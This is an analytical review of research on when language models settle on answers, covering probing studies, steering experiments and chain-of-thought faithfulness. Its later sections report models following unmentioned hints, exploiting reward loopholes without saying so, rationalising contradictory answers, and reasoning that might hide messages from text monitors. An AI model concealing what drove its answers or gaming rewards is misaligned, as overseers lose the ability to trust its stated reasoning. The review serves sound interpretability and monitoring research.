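Dispositional accounts identify a belief with a tendency to respond in certain ways. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel considers people who sincerely judge that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act as though they were not. He argues that it is not quite right to say either that they believe in equality or that they don't. A model that gives one answer after reasoning and another when interrupted, as Gemma 2 9B often did on sports questions, may be a similar in-between case.

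Malmgren, in *Beliefs as Dispositions to Make Judgments*, discusses Declan Smithies's view that beliefs are dispositions to cause conscious judgements. If judgements in this sense must be conscious, probing a model for an answer could not establish that it had made a judgement unless there were independent reason to think the model was conscious.

Interpretationists, of whom Daniel Dennett is the best known, hold roughly that a system believes something if attributing the belief makes good sense of its behaviour. On this view, the belief doesn't have to be any particular vector. Forced answering may be better evidence for them than a probe because it shows what the model would do if stopped, although a single choice among four letters is very little behaviour to interpret. Internal evidence is still useful on either kind of account because it can help predict how a model will behave in untested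 situations.

Another doubt is that language models produce only the outward signs of judgement. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, asked six models to evaluate news outlets and compared the results with expert ratings and with evaluations by people who followed the same structured procedure. The models often matched the experts, but the criteria that seemed to guide them differed consistently from the human ones. The models also showed political asymmetries and tended to confuse the form of language with reliability. Loru and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on word associations and statistical regularities instead of reasoning about context. They call the resulting illusion of knowledge "epistemia".

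*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the stronger claim that language models form no beliefs or models of the world. It describes them as systems that complete patterns by, in effect, walking through a vast graph of transitions between pieces of language. An article in Scientific American states the same position: "Where a human judges, a model correlates."

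The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than that. Loru and colleagues compared evaluations and the criteria apparent in them, which is indirect evidence about the process inside a model. They state their conclusion cautiously. People also rely on associations and surface cues, and Shah and Velleman allow that wishful thinking sometimes influences genuine beliefs.

Describing a model as moving between pieces of text does not rule out also describing it in terms of what it represents. The network that compares faces only multiplies and adds numbers, yet one of its variables indicates whether two faces match. The worry is still a good reason to test whether a model's verdict changes with the evidence or with the wording.

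### When a brain stops weighing evidence

Neuroscientists have a more concrete criterion for when a decision is complete. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2023, *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode underlie perceptual decision-making*) recorded neurons in the frontal cortex and striatum of rats as the animals accumulated pulses of sensory evidence. From this activity they estimated when the rat committed to a choice on each trial, the "neurally inferred time of commitment" (nTc). The nTc varied widely from trial to trial and was not tied to the timing of the stimulus or the response.

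If T is the moment of commitment, evidence should affect the choice before T and have no effect afterwards. Let w(t) be how much a pulse at time t changes the probability of the choice it favours. The prediction is then

w(t) > 0 for t < T, and w(t) = 0 for t > T.

The published version, *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (2025), reports that the rats' behaviour confirmed this. The test is stronger than checking whether a preference stays the same, because it adds new evidence that could have changed the preference.

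Work on monkeys suggests how a brain might end a decision. Gabriel Stine and colleagues recorded from two brain areas while monkeys reported decisions with eye movements. Activity in the lateral intraparietal cortex tracked the accumulating evidence, and the superior colliculus produced a burst of activity at the end of the decision. When the researchers inactivated part of the superior colliculus, the monkeys needed a stronger signal from the cortex to finish deciding, as if the mechanism that detects sufficient evidence had become less sensitive.

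An invented example shows why ignoring later evidence is a poor sign of good judgement. An animal has to choose the side with more pulses, and it commits once one side is three ahead. The first five pulses are right, right, left, right, right, so it commits to the right with the count at four to one. The next four are on the left, which makes the final count five to four in favour of the left. The animal gets the answer wrong because it stopped weighing the evidence.

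Stopping early can still be sensible for an action, since waiting has disadvantages and the animal has to move eventually. Belief is different, because a juror who has voted can still learn from a new witness that the verdict was mistaken. As Helton notes, many philosophers hold that a state must be responsive to evidence in some way to count as a belief. A state that nothing could change would meet the neuroscientific criterion but not this one.

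The two ideas are compatible if settling a question means that one stops working on it but can still reopen it. The person who has finished checking the sum no longer goes over the column, but would do so again if someone found a missing receipt. A model's preference may survive its further reasoning because the model has settled the question in this sense, or only because the reasoning contained nothing new.

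### Five requirements

The accounts above suggest five testable requirements, illustrated here with the verdict "plausible" on the Mbappé sentence. How much each one matters depends on the theory. A dispositionalist, for example, would give most weight to the fourth, and anyone who thinks judgement requires consciousness would find all five insufficient.

1. Endorsement over mere consideration. The state should occur when the model takes the sentence to be plausible, and not whenever it represents that possibility. Researchers could compare it with cases where the prompt only raises the question, attributes the verdict to someone else, or asks the model to assume it for the sake of argument. If the same state appears in all of these, it represents a content that the model may or may not endorse.

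2. Closure of the question. After the supposed judgement, the model should treat the matter as settled. A forced choice can't show this by itself, since it also produces guesses. Researchers could add the option "undecided", with a benefit for using it when unsure, and see whether the model stops choosing it at the point where the state appears. The question should also reopen if important new evidence arrives.

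3. Sensitivity to reasons. The state should change with facts that bear on the answer and stay the same when irrelevant features change. Replacing Mbappé with a basketball player should shift it towards "implausible". Rewording the prompt, reordering the options or mentioning which answer the user hopes for should not.

4. Use across different tasks. A judgement that the sentence is plausible should affect more than the choice between two options. It should also affect whether the model would accept the sentence in a match report, how it would explain the sentence to a child, and how much it would bet on its answer. Changing the state should change these responses together, in ways that fit one another. A state that affects only the output "(A)" may be no more than preparation for writing a letter.

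5. The possibility of being mistaken. The state should sometimes indicate "plausible" when the sentence is not plausible, and that error should help explain the model's wrong answer. Researchers would need to test it on questions that the model gets wrong, and to separate false verdicts from failed forecasts. If the state indicates "plausible" for an implausible sentence and the model then corrects itself while reasoning, an answer probe has made a bad prediction, but the model may have made a false judgement and revised it.

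## Whether the measured states meet those requirements

Results from studies of early answers bear on all five requirements: endorsement, closure, sensitivity to reasons, use across tasks and the possibility of being mistaken. They bear on some more directly than others, and the researchers did not set out to test any of them.

### Answers held for a time

Endorsing an answer means taking it to be true, which is more than representing it as a possibility. The most useful evidence on endorsement comes from the mid-guesses that Scalena and colleagues found. A model forced to answer partway through its reasoning may give one answer with some confidence and later settle on another. Perhaps it only considered the earlier answer but endorsed the later one. If so, comparing its internal states at the two points could show what endorsement looks like in a model.

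Scalena and colleagues checked whether the same mid-guesses recur when a model reasons about the same problem again. If A and B are the sets of mid-guesses in two separate chains, their overlap is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of answers found in both chains divided by the number of different answers found in either. Two chains with six mid-guesses each, five of them shared, have an overlap of 5/7, or about 0.71. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, 0.71 was the median.

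Mid-guesses therefore depend heavily on the problem, but they could still be intermediate results. If the answer is twice some other number, most chains will reach that number first, and a model interrupted there may output it. Multiple-choice questions largely rule this out, because an option letter can't be an intermediate result. In 409 of 626 chains on GPQA-Diamond, gpt-oss-20b made at least one confident mid-guess, favouring an option for a while and then dropping it.

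By definition, a confident mid-guess differs from a final guess only in what happens later. Suppose a model's leading answer is 27 after two sentences and 15 from the fourth sentence onwards. If a token limit had stopped the model after the second sentence, the same internal state would have counted as a final guess of 27.

How long an answer lasts is a poor sign of whether it was endorsed, in people as well as in models. Someone who is sure at breakfast that it is Tuesday, and learns at lunch that it is Wednesday, still judged at breakfast that it was Tuesday. Likewise, a model could endorse an intermediate guess and later revise it, or keep a guess to the end without ever endorsing it because nothing prompted a change.

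The label "final guess" may still correspond to something present in the model when it makes the guess. Scalena and colleagues' probes use only the current sentence and earlier ones, so later text can't influence them. With gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the probes first signalled a final guess at or shortly after the commitment boundary in 92% of chains, and too early in 6%. If mid-guesses and final guesses looked the same in the model's internal states, false alarms should have been more common in chains with mid-guesses.

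That difference need not be endorsement. A probe could instead detect that final guesses come later, follow a more complete derivation, or are usually correct. They are usually correct because the researchers kept only chains in which reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer. Scalena and colleagues report when their probes fired, but not how often the probes misclassified one kind of guess as the other.

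### Whether an active concept is a verdict

Cox and colleagues think the state at the colon probably contains general concepts such as "implausible" rather than a statement like "my answer is A". When they decoded the direction for anachronisms, they found words such as "impossible" near the top, not answer labels. Their interpretation is also relevant to whether the state counts as endorsement.

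They consider it reasonable to call such a concept the "pre-committed answer" if it is active while the model processes a question and a human observer could infer the answer from it. This definition is too weak for a judgement, because an observer can also infer things from objects that make no judgements, such as inferring from muddy boots that someone has been in the garden.

The concept "implausible" could be active at the end of the Mbappé prompt because the prompt lists it as an option, because something in the sentence is odd, or because the model has judged the sentence implausible. The list of options can't explain the probes' success, since every sports prompt includes both "plausible" and "implausible". Researchers could separate the other two explanations by showing the model one plausible and one implausible sentence and asking about only one. If "implausible" is active whichever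 sentence the question is about, it is a reaction to oddity, but if it is active only when the question is about the implausible sentence, it is closer to a judgment.

An experiment with the Jacobian lens, which decodes the words that a vector would tend to promote, suggests that active concepts can depend on the question. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same passage after two different questions. When the question was what word comes next, "past" never appeared in the lens while the model read the passage. The model's prediction still had the right tense, so it could use the tense without activating the word for it. When the question was when the events took place, "past" did appear.

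Other results from the same paper show that a concept can be active without any verdict. The researchers told the model to ignore a topic while it copied an unrelated sentence. The topic appeared in the lens more often than when the prompt did not mention it, but less often than when they told the model to think about it. Under some conditions, a bare mention activated a concept almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it.

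The evidence therefore does not establish endorsement. Models favour candidate answers and drop them, and an observer can infer the answer from concepts in the models' states. Establishing endorsement would require evidence of a state that appears when the model accepts an answer but not when it merely mentions the answer or assumes it for the sake of argument.

### Closing the question

After settling a question, a model should stop treating it as open. The best evidence that models have some general signal that a question is settled is that Scalena and colleagues' probes transfer between tasks. The probes were trained only on MATH-500. With gpt-oss-20b, they detected the final guess at the boundary or soon after in 69 to 97% of chains on the other three problem sets, which include logic puzzles and multiple-choice science questions, and fired too early in 3 to 20%. The probes must therefore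 have learned more than how to recognise particular mathematical answers, but they may have learned how the model writes once it has a result.

To see whether models reopen questions, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark each reasoning step that was a backtrack, a sudden realisation or a reconsideration. They then compared the DeepSeek-R1 chains on MMLU in which the probe's confidence never fell below 90% with the rest.

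| Changes of course per 100 steps | Steadily confident chains | Other chains |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsiderations | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Realisations | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Backtracks | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 | 4.5 |

Boppana and colleagues conclude that changes of course reflect genuine uncertainty. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that these steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's forecast, but the table doesn't support that. A steadily confident chain of 100 steps still contains two changes of course on average, compared with four or five in the other chains. That second group also includes any chain in which the probe's confidence dipped even slightly below 90%, so it isn't limited to chains with large shifts.

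Question difficulty could explain some of the difference. A hard question may lower the probe's confidence and make the model write "wait" more often, even if neither affects the other.

The 90% figure also measures the probe's confidence, not the model's. Boppana and colleagues found that the probe was well calibrated, so predictions it made with 90% confidence were right about 90% of the time. But a probe can confidently predict the answer of a model that has not yet committed to one, just as an observer can be 90% sure what a hesitant person will choose.

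Changes of course in a written chain of reasoning also don't show that the question was still open if the model's confidence stayed steady throughout. A person may check the sum on a bill without expecting a different total, and the model could be doing something similar. It could also have learned to write phrases that signal a change of course, whatever its state.

The evidence for closure is partial. Preferences stop changing, and a signal of this stability transfers between tasks. But forced answering doesn't offer "undecided" as an option, so it can't show whether the model regards the matter as settled.

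### Sensitivity to reasons

If the state that a probe detects is sensitive to reasons, the probe's forecast should change when the model's reasoning brings up a consideration that favors a different answer. The forecast did change on the question about Python's print statement, once the reasoning reached the difference between versions 2 and 3.

Boppana and colleagues tested whether this happens in general. They counted a shift whenever the probability of the leading answer changed by 20% between consecutive steps. They asked whether a change of course was more likely in the 10 steps after a shift, and vice versa.

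The results were inconsistent. In DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one, but this pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond. A reconsideration did not make a later shift much more likely on either set. In GPT-OSS 120B's reasoning, reconsiderations tended to come before shifts on both sets. The results also varied substantially with the window length and the minimum shift size that the researchers chose.

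The model may be responding to a reason it has just written if the text changes before the forecast, or describing a change that has already happened if the forecast changes first. GPT-OSS looks more like the first case and DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU more like the second, but the results are too unstable to support a general claim about either model.

Experiments that edit a model's written reasoning give clearer evidence that reasons can affect its answers. Cox and colleagues found that misleading reasoning changed some answers in every model they tested, on every task. These changes count as sensitivity to reasons because the edits worked by implying a different conclusion. However, the experiments measure the final answer, not the model's state before the reasoning.

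The evidence about that earlier state is indirect. The probes' scores at the colon separate sentences the model will call plausible from those it will call implausible, so the state must vary with something in the sentence. That could be the relevant facts or wording that usually accompanies them. Replacing Mbappé with a basketball player would help show which. On present evidence, the models' answers meet this requirement to a fair degree, but it is unclear whether their early states do.

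### Use in more than one task

A judgement should influence more than one kind of response. Zhang and colleagues ran a related test of whether a probe for the model's preference still works when the prompt changes. They trained linear probes to predict δ, the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no", from the vector at layer 21 of Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

Within a single prompt format, the probes' predictions correlated with the true δ at 0.955 for the basic question about even sums, 0.950 for the reworded version and 0.929 for the version answered with "affirmative" or "negative". For probes trained on the other formats and tested on the reworded one, the correlation fell to between 0.38 and 0.44. The share of the variation in δ that a linear prediction accounts for is the square of the correlation, so for the reworded version it fell from about 90% to between 14 and 19%.

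The probes transferred better to new answer words than to a reworded prompt. Correcting for differences in the average and spread of the vectors did not restore the transfer, and sometimes turned the correlation negative. One probe trained on all three formats worked well. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vectors from the different formats contain shared information about the answer but represent it along different directions.

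The pooled probe's success makes the failure less decisive. That probe is also linear, so a single direction predicts δ in all three formats. Many directions may predict δ in two formats but not the third, and training data from only two formats isn't enough to identify the ones that work in all three. The failure may therefore be partly due to the probes' training data.

Whether a probe transfers is also a separate question from whether the model uses what the probe detects. A model could represent its preference differently in two formats and still use it properly in both, just as people can write the same belief in two languages. But the result does show that a direction found with one prompt doesn't necessarily represent the answer in every other. Without a direction that carries over, it is harder to test whether changing a preference in one place changes several responses.

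There is better evidence that models use some concepts flexibly. Anthropic reports that once "France" is active in the representations that the Jacobian lens detects, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. But "France" is a topic, and recalling France's currency does not require a verdict about France. The experiment does not show whether a state representing "this sentence is implausible" also affects how the model would bet on the sentence or whether it would accept the sentence in a match report.

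### Choosing a document without mentioning the conflict

If a model judges one source right and another wrong, that judgement might affect both its answer and what it says about the sources. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) studied the model's answers separately from its statements about the sources, using two small models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Gemma 3 1B. Each question came with two documents that gave incompatible answers, such as 1996 and 1989 for the date of the first Pokémon game.

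Even with an instruction in the prompt to report any conflict, Qwen did so in only 35.3% of 1,500 responses and declined to take a side in 22.4%. When asked about Pokémon, it gave 1989 as the first game's release year and did not mention 1996.

Assefa and Cho built a probe for the chosen document in the same way as Cox and colleagues. In Qwen, it had an AUC of 0.994 when they averaged the vectors over the answer's tokens. The probe still followed the document that the answer came from when they swapped the order of the documents, so it was not just detecting position.

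Steering along this direction changed some of Qwen's choices. Without steering, it chose the second document's answer in 51.5% of 200 cases. Steering towards that document raised the share to 74.7% of the cases with a clear choice, and steering away from it lowered the share to 32.2%. Steering along a random direction left the share between 51.0% and 52.3%. The effect was much weaker in Gemma, where steering changed the chosen document in 28 of 960 cases, compared with 2 of 960 for a random direction.

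In Qwen, the model's choice became clearly decodable only around the words of the answer, where a reader with both documents could see it too. Probes at the end of the prompt and at the first token of the response were much weaker. The evidence shows that the model does not disclose that the documents disagree, but it does not show a secret choice made long before answering, as the paper's title suggests.

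The probe for whether the model would mention the conflict worked best at an earlier position, the last token before the response, and at layer 17 instead of layer 13. It was weaker, with an AUC of 0.77. Assefa and Cho also steered Qwen in 109 cases where it had ignored the instruction to report a conflict. Combining a direction for disclosure with one against picking a side made it mention the conflict in 46 of them, but 56 answers remained one-sided.

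The choice of document and the mention of the conflict therefore seem to depend on partly separate states. This is consistent with the model copying an answer from one document without forming any view of the other. It is also consistent with the model judging one document to be wrong, because people who believe one source often don't mention the other. A better test would be to ask the model which document is mistaken and why, then see whether steering its choice also changes its explanation.

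### Reporting an answer that the model has not written

A model can also use a judgement by reporting it when asked. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", the lens showed "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the representation of soccer for that of rugby, the model reported that it had been thinking of rugby. Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most probable outputs in 88% of trials.

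This shows that the state influences the report. It is weaker evidence that the model reported an earlier choice, because the researchers decoded the sport at the token just before its name, where the vector has to contain the next word anyway. The model may not have chosen a sport until it had to name one.

In a second experiment, the gap between state and report was longer. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. They added the representation of a word such as "lightning" while the model was reading the user's message. In most trials, the model later named the word, and did so only at the point in its reply where the report belonged. However, the researchers had started the reply with a claim to have detected a thought, so the experiment shows that the model can name an implanted concept, but not that it would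 have noticed one unprompted. The implanted word was also not an answer that the model had worked out for itself.

A third experiment did involve an answer. The model was supposed to evaluate 3² − 2 without writing it out while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither number appeared in the text. Evidently, a model can hold a computed answer without writing it. Researchers could test whether it can also report that answer by replacing "seven" with "eight" during the copying, ending the intervention, and asking for the result several sentences later.

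Not everything a probe can decode will be available for such a report. Gurnee and colleagues split concept representations into the part their lens captures, which accounted for 6 to 7% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the part the lens captures put the new item among the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest with equal strength. An ordinary answer probe uses whatever part of the vector best predicts the answer, so it could succeed with information the model cannot put into words.

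The models use some simple concepts across tasks, which meets one of the requirements, but there is not yet comparable evidence that they use a verdict on a question in this way.

### Being wrong about the question

Early states can favor wrong answers, so they do not only track which answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues had a model compare sums. When it answered wrongly, its preference had usually settled on the wrong answer before it wrote the verdict.

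A measured state that predicts a model's wrong answer may represent only what the model is about to answer, not what is correct, so the wrong answer does not show that the state is mistaken. It is hard to tell these two possibilities apart using ordinary responses, because the model normally writes the answer that it represents as correct.

Researchers could test whether a state represents the model's upcoming output or the correct answer by asking the model to give a wrong answer on purpose. The state should then point to the wrong answer if it represents the output, and still point to the right one if it represents what is correct. The same comparison would work for a story in which a character gets the answer wrong.

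Scalena and colleagues identify mid-guesses, where the model favours a wrong answer and later corrects it, by forcing the model to answer. These look like natural examples of mistakes, but the forced answer can't also serve as independent evidence that an internal mistake caused it. The Python question is more suggestive, though it is a single case. The probe's early forecast was the answer that would be right in Python 2, which is the mistake someone would make by confusing the versions. That looks more like an error in the model than noise in the probe. The measured states can accompany wrong answers, but whether they are false representations of the correct answer is still open.

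### Information, a limited role or a full judgement

On the weakest reading, an early state contains only information from which a probe can predict the answer. This is the safest reading when a probe is the only evidence, or when a model often changes its answer if it can't reason first, as Gemma 2 9B did on sports questions. It fits less well when a model is forced to answer early and its answers agree with the probe from the start, as with DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, because the model itself can already turn the information into an answer.

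On an intermediate reading, the state works somewhat like a judgement but is not available for every purpose that a person's judgement would serve. It favours one answer, varies with the facts, can accompany mistakes and helps to produce the output. This reading is plausible for easy recall questions and some yes/no questions, but the evidence for its parts comes from different models. Boppana and colleagues find a usable answer early but do not intervene on it, while Cox and colleagues intervene on answers but keep steering until the model has finished writing.

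Preferring the intermediate reading to the weakest one should require all the evidence below from one model on the same questions. The model should choose the predicted answer when forced to choose, and should rarely choose "undecided" if that is an option. Reversing the state before the reasoning, with no further intervention, should change the final answer far more often than a matched control does. If the control changed it as often, or if a classifier given only the prompt predicted the answer as accurately as the probe, the weakest reading would be enough to explain the results.

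If the measured state is a full judgement, reversing the model's verdict on the Mbappé sentence should change its final answer, its explanation, its bet and its report of what it thinks so far, in ways that fit together. The state should be absent when the model only assumes the verdict, and should stay accurate about the sentence when the model has to answer wrongly on purpose. These results would be good reason to move from the intermediate reading to full judgement. If reversing the state changed only the choice between "(A)" and "(B)", however strongly, its role would be limited to selecting an answer.

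## What early settling implies for the faithfulness of stated reasoning

A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that produced the answer. Researchers use the word for at least three properties, which early settling affects differently. For the model's reasoning about Mbappé, they are:

1. Production: whether writing the text helped the model reach "plausible".
2. Timing: whether the text shows when the model reached "plausible".
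3. Reasons: whether the text gives the considerations that decided the answer, such as that Mbappé is a footballer.

Early settling is direct evidence only of when a model reaches its answer. Suppose the model favoured "plausible" from the colon onwards, then wrote a paragraph that weighed both options and gave its verdict in the last sentence. The paragraph would give a false impression of when the model reached its answer. It could still give the model's actual reasons if the model favoured "plausible" at the colon because Mbappé is a footballer. The written reasoning could also still affect the answer, since models often abandon an early answer when someone edits their reasoning to imply the opposite.

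Written reasoning can also leave out a reason even when the model settles on its answer only after working through that reasoning. For example, a model might need every line of a calculation to get its result, yet never mention that it chose the method because the user hinted at it.

In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), nostalgebraist, the blogger who introduced the logit lens, argues that many experiments test something narrower than any of these properties: whether the final answer depends only on the text of the chain. An accurate chain can fail this test. If a question is easy, a single computation may produce both the text and the answer, and the text can describe that computation correctly even though the answer doesn't depend on the text. A misleading chain can also pass, for example if its wording encodes a hidden message and the model's answer depends on that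 message instead of the visible argument.

### Comparing the text with an internal signal

Li and colleagues compared when a model commits to the correct answer internally with when that answer appears in its written reasoning, across nine open models and seven reasoning benchmarks. At the end of each reasoning step, they used the logit lens to get the probability of the correct answer, and they counted the model as committed if that probability was above 0.3. They counted the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer had appeared anywhere in it. The agreement score is the share of steps at which both conditions held or neither did.

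The average was 61.9%, but scores varied much more by benchmark than by model. Llama 3.1 8B scored 91.4% on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems about made-up categories, while Qwen2.5-32B scored 4.4% on the planning task ProsQA.

Li and colleagues then sorted 168,302 mismatches into five overlapping types. The most common, at 58.0%, was the "confabulated step", where the signal disagrees with the text but barely changes from the previous step. They conclude that models typically settle on an answer and then keep writing plausible reasoning. They say that "confabulated" is only a label for this timing pattern, so the reasoning in such a step isn't necessarily made up. In one of their examples, the steps are logically valid.

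The definition also covers cases in which the model did not settle early. The two invented responses below show why.

| Step | A: probability of correct answer | A: answer in text yet? | B: probability of correct answer | B: answer in text yet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | no | 0.01 | no |
| 2 | 0.60 | no | 0.01 | yes |
| 3 | 0.61 | no | 0.01 | yes |
| 4 | 0.61 | no | 0.01 | yes |
| 5 | 0.95 | yes | 0.95 | yes |

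Both responses have an agreement score of 40%. In A, the signal appears three steps before the text, as it would if the model had settled early, while in B the text appears first. A mismatch counts as confabulated if the probability has changed by less than 0.02, so A has two confabulated steps and B has three.

Something like B happens in practice. While solving a mathematics problem whose answer is 16, Qwen2.5-14B wrote an inequality ending in "= 16" when the signal was 0.00. The signal rose to 1.00 one step later, when the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16." A logit lens predicts the next token, so it can miss an answer the model has just written down.

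Such cases may be common. An estimated 85.4% of confabulated steps came from responses in which the signal did not lead the text by two or more steps. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the text tended to mention the correct answer before the signal appeared, though the model may only have been discussing that option. Li and colleagues use the 85.4% figure to argue that confabulated steps are not just a by-product of early commitment. The figure also means that most of these steps are poor evidence for early commitment.

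The signal also tracks the correct answer, not the model's own answer. If a model settles early on a wrong answer and never mentions the right one, the signal and the text agree at every step. Llama 3.1 8B had an agreement score of 77.9% on GPQA-Diamond, but in a separate test on 40 questions from that benchmark, it initially got none right. Much of the agreement may come from steps where neither the signal nor the text had reached the correct answer.

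The 61.9% therefore doesn't clearly measure how well chains of thought show when models settle on an answer. A better measure would track the model's own eventual answer, as forced answering does, and report separately how often the signal comes before the text and how often it comes after.

### Replacing and cutting the later text

Li and colleagues also tested whether confabulated steps help produce the answer. They replaced one such step with an equally long piece of another response, left the rest of the chain intact and made the model answer. Over 1,733 responses, accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from no change. Replacing a nearby step or a random one lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

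Confabulated steps thus mattered less than others, but no single step mattered much, probably because the model still had the rest of its reasoning in context. The average also combines opposite effects, since accuracy rose by 9.7 points on a task about tracking shuffled objects and fell by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA.

In a second test, they cut the chain at a confabulated step and made the model answer there. Its accuracy was 7.8 points higher than when they cut the same chain at a random step. Part of that gap arises because they picked the confabulated step at which the correct answer had the highest probability. The gain over a cut one or two steps away was only 2.8 points, and it varied by task.

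| Benchmark | Gain from cutting at the confabulated step instead of nearby (points) |
|---|---|
| ProsQA (39 responses) | +10.3 |
| Logical Deduction | +8.0 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | +7.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | +4.5 |
| MATH-500 | −0.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | −0.6 |
| PrOntoQA | −4.5 |

Only the four gains are statistically significant. Li and colleagues infer that later text is padding on tasks with simple answers, and that the cut may remove real computation on harder tasks. The results near zero don't establish the claim about harder tasks, because they show only that the two cuts worked equally well.

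ProsQA seems to be the clearest case where a chain of thought helps produce the answer but doesn't reliably show when the model settled on it. The models almost never answered its questions correctly without a chain of thought and were right more than 94% of the time with one, so the text appears to be essential. Yet the agreement score was below 35% for all the models in that comparison. Li and colleagues suggest that chains may be least informative about timing where they help most, but the data don't support this as a general pattern. Across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, the correlation between agreement and the benefit of reasoning was −0.42, but it was +0.09 when ProsQA was excluded.

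Even the ProsQA result is doubtful. In one response, the signal was above 0.8 from the first step, although models almost never answered such questions correctly without reasoning. As in the ablation tests on ProsQA, the answer token may be a word fragment that recurs throughout the reasoning, so the lens may have been detecting the next word instead of a finished answer. The near-zero scores are also odd, because each question names two candidates and guessing between them should score far higher. Some direct answers may have been correct but in a form that the scoring didn't recognise.

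### Influences that the text does not mention

Other studies of faithfulness look only at behaviour, and most of them concern the reasons models give for their answers. Turpin and colleagues (2023) biased models towards a particular answer by adding features to their prompts. The models then wrote reasoning that supported that answer and did not mention the added features. One model judged the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" implausible, giving as its reason that the phrase is uncommon in soccer, although "the eighteen" refers to the eighteen-yard box.

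The truncation tests by Lanham and colleagues, from the same year, instead examine whether the written reasoning produces the answer. The researchers defined post-hoc reasoning as reasoning produced after a conclusion is already guaranteed, and they saw "no strong reason to believe" that it would be faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) recounts that, within one family of models, the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model depended on the written reasoning more than those of smaller or larger models. A plausible explanation is that the smallest models gain little from reasoning and the largest often don't need it. In that case, the measure reflects how hard the questions are for a model more than how honest its explanations are.

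*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) extended the work on biased prompts to reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often followed misleading hints without mentioning them in their chains of thought. The researchers also trained models in environments with loopholes that gave high scores for illegitimate solutions. The models learned to use the loopholes, but in most of the environments their chains of thought almost never mentioned doing so. Training that rewarded correct answers made the chains of thought somewhat more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

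Models can also rationalise without a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time. In the workshop version of the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 16.3% of pairs unfaithfully, ChatGPT-4o 7.0% and DeepSeek-R1 5.3%. The researchers attribute these contradictory answers to an underlying leaning towards yes or no.

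These experiments don't show when the models settled on an answer. A hint might fix the answer before the model writes any reasoning, or it might affect the reasoning as the model writes it, for instance by making the model stop as soon as it finds an argument for the hinted option. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence by tracing computation inside a model. In one case, the model worked backwards from an answer the user had suggested.

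### Probing for motivated reasoning

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tried to detect the influence of hints from activations. They gave Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was either an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag in the prompt that marked one option as correct. If h is the hinted option, a the answer without the hint and a′ the answer with it, a response is

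- motivated if a ≠ h and a′ = h,
- aligned if a = h and a′ = h,
- resistant if a ≠ h and a′ = a.

They kept only responses whose reasoning did not mention the hint, and trained nonlinear probes to separate the first two kinds. Probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small language model given the whole chain. Probes applied at the end did better, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a narrow one for Llama. When the early probes also had to tell motivated responses from resistant ones, their AUC was 0.65 to 0.82.

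Motivated and aligned responses both end on the hinted option, and they differ only in whether the model would have chosen that option without the hint. A probe could tell them apart by detecting that the hinted option fits the question badly, so its success doesn't establish that the model decides to follow the hint and then makes up reasons. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that they don't know which features their probes use or whether those features help cause the behaviour.

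The comparison with GPT-5-nano also gives the probes an advantage. The researchers trained the probes on thousands of labelled examples, whereas GPT-5-nano worked from a description of how the hint had been inserted. They had also removed the chains that mentioned the hint, which are the easiest for a text monitor to catch. A larger model might do better than GPT-5-nano as the monitor.

In a related test, Mirtaheri and Belkin tried to recover which option the hint had named. For Qwen on MMLU, with an expert's opinion as the hint, the accuracy of a probe at layer 20 was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to the chance rate of 25% in the middle, and 95% at the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. The hint stayed in the prompt throughout, so a failed probe midway through the reasoning does not show that the hint has stopped mattering.

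### In defence of text written afterwards

One reply to the charge of unfaithfulness is that a model may keep writing after it settles on an answer in order to check it. Li and colleagues looked for signs of such checking in 314 responses and found that the committed answer never changed during a confabulated step. But this doesn't rule out checking. A step counts as confabulated only if the signal hardly moves, so a check that overturned the answer would have received a different label, and a check that found no error would have left the answer unchanged.

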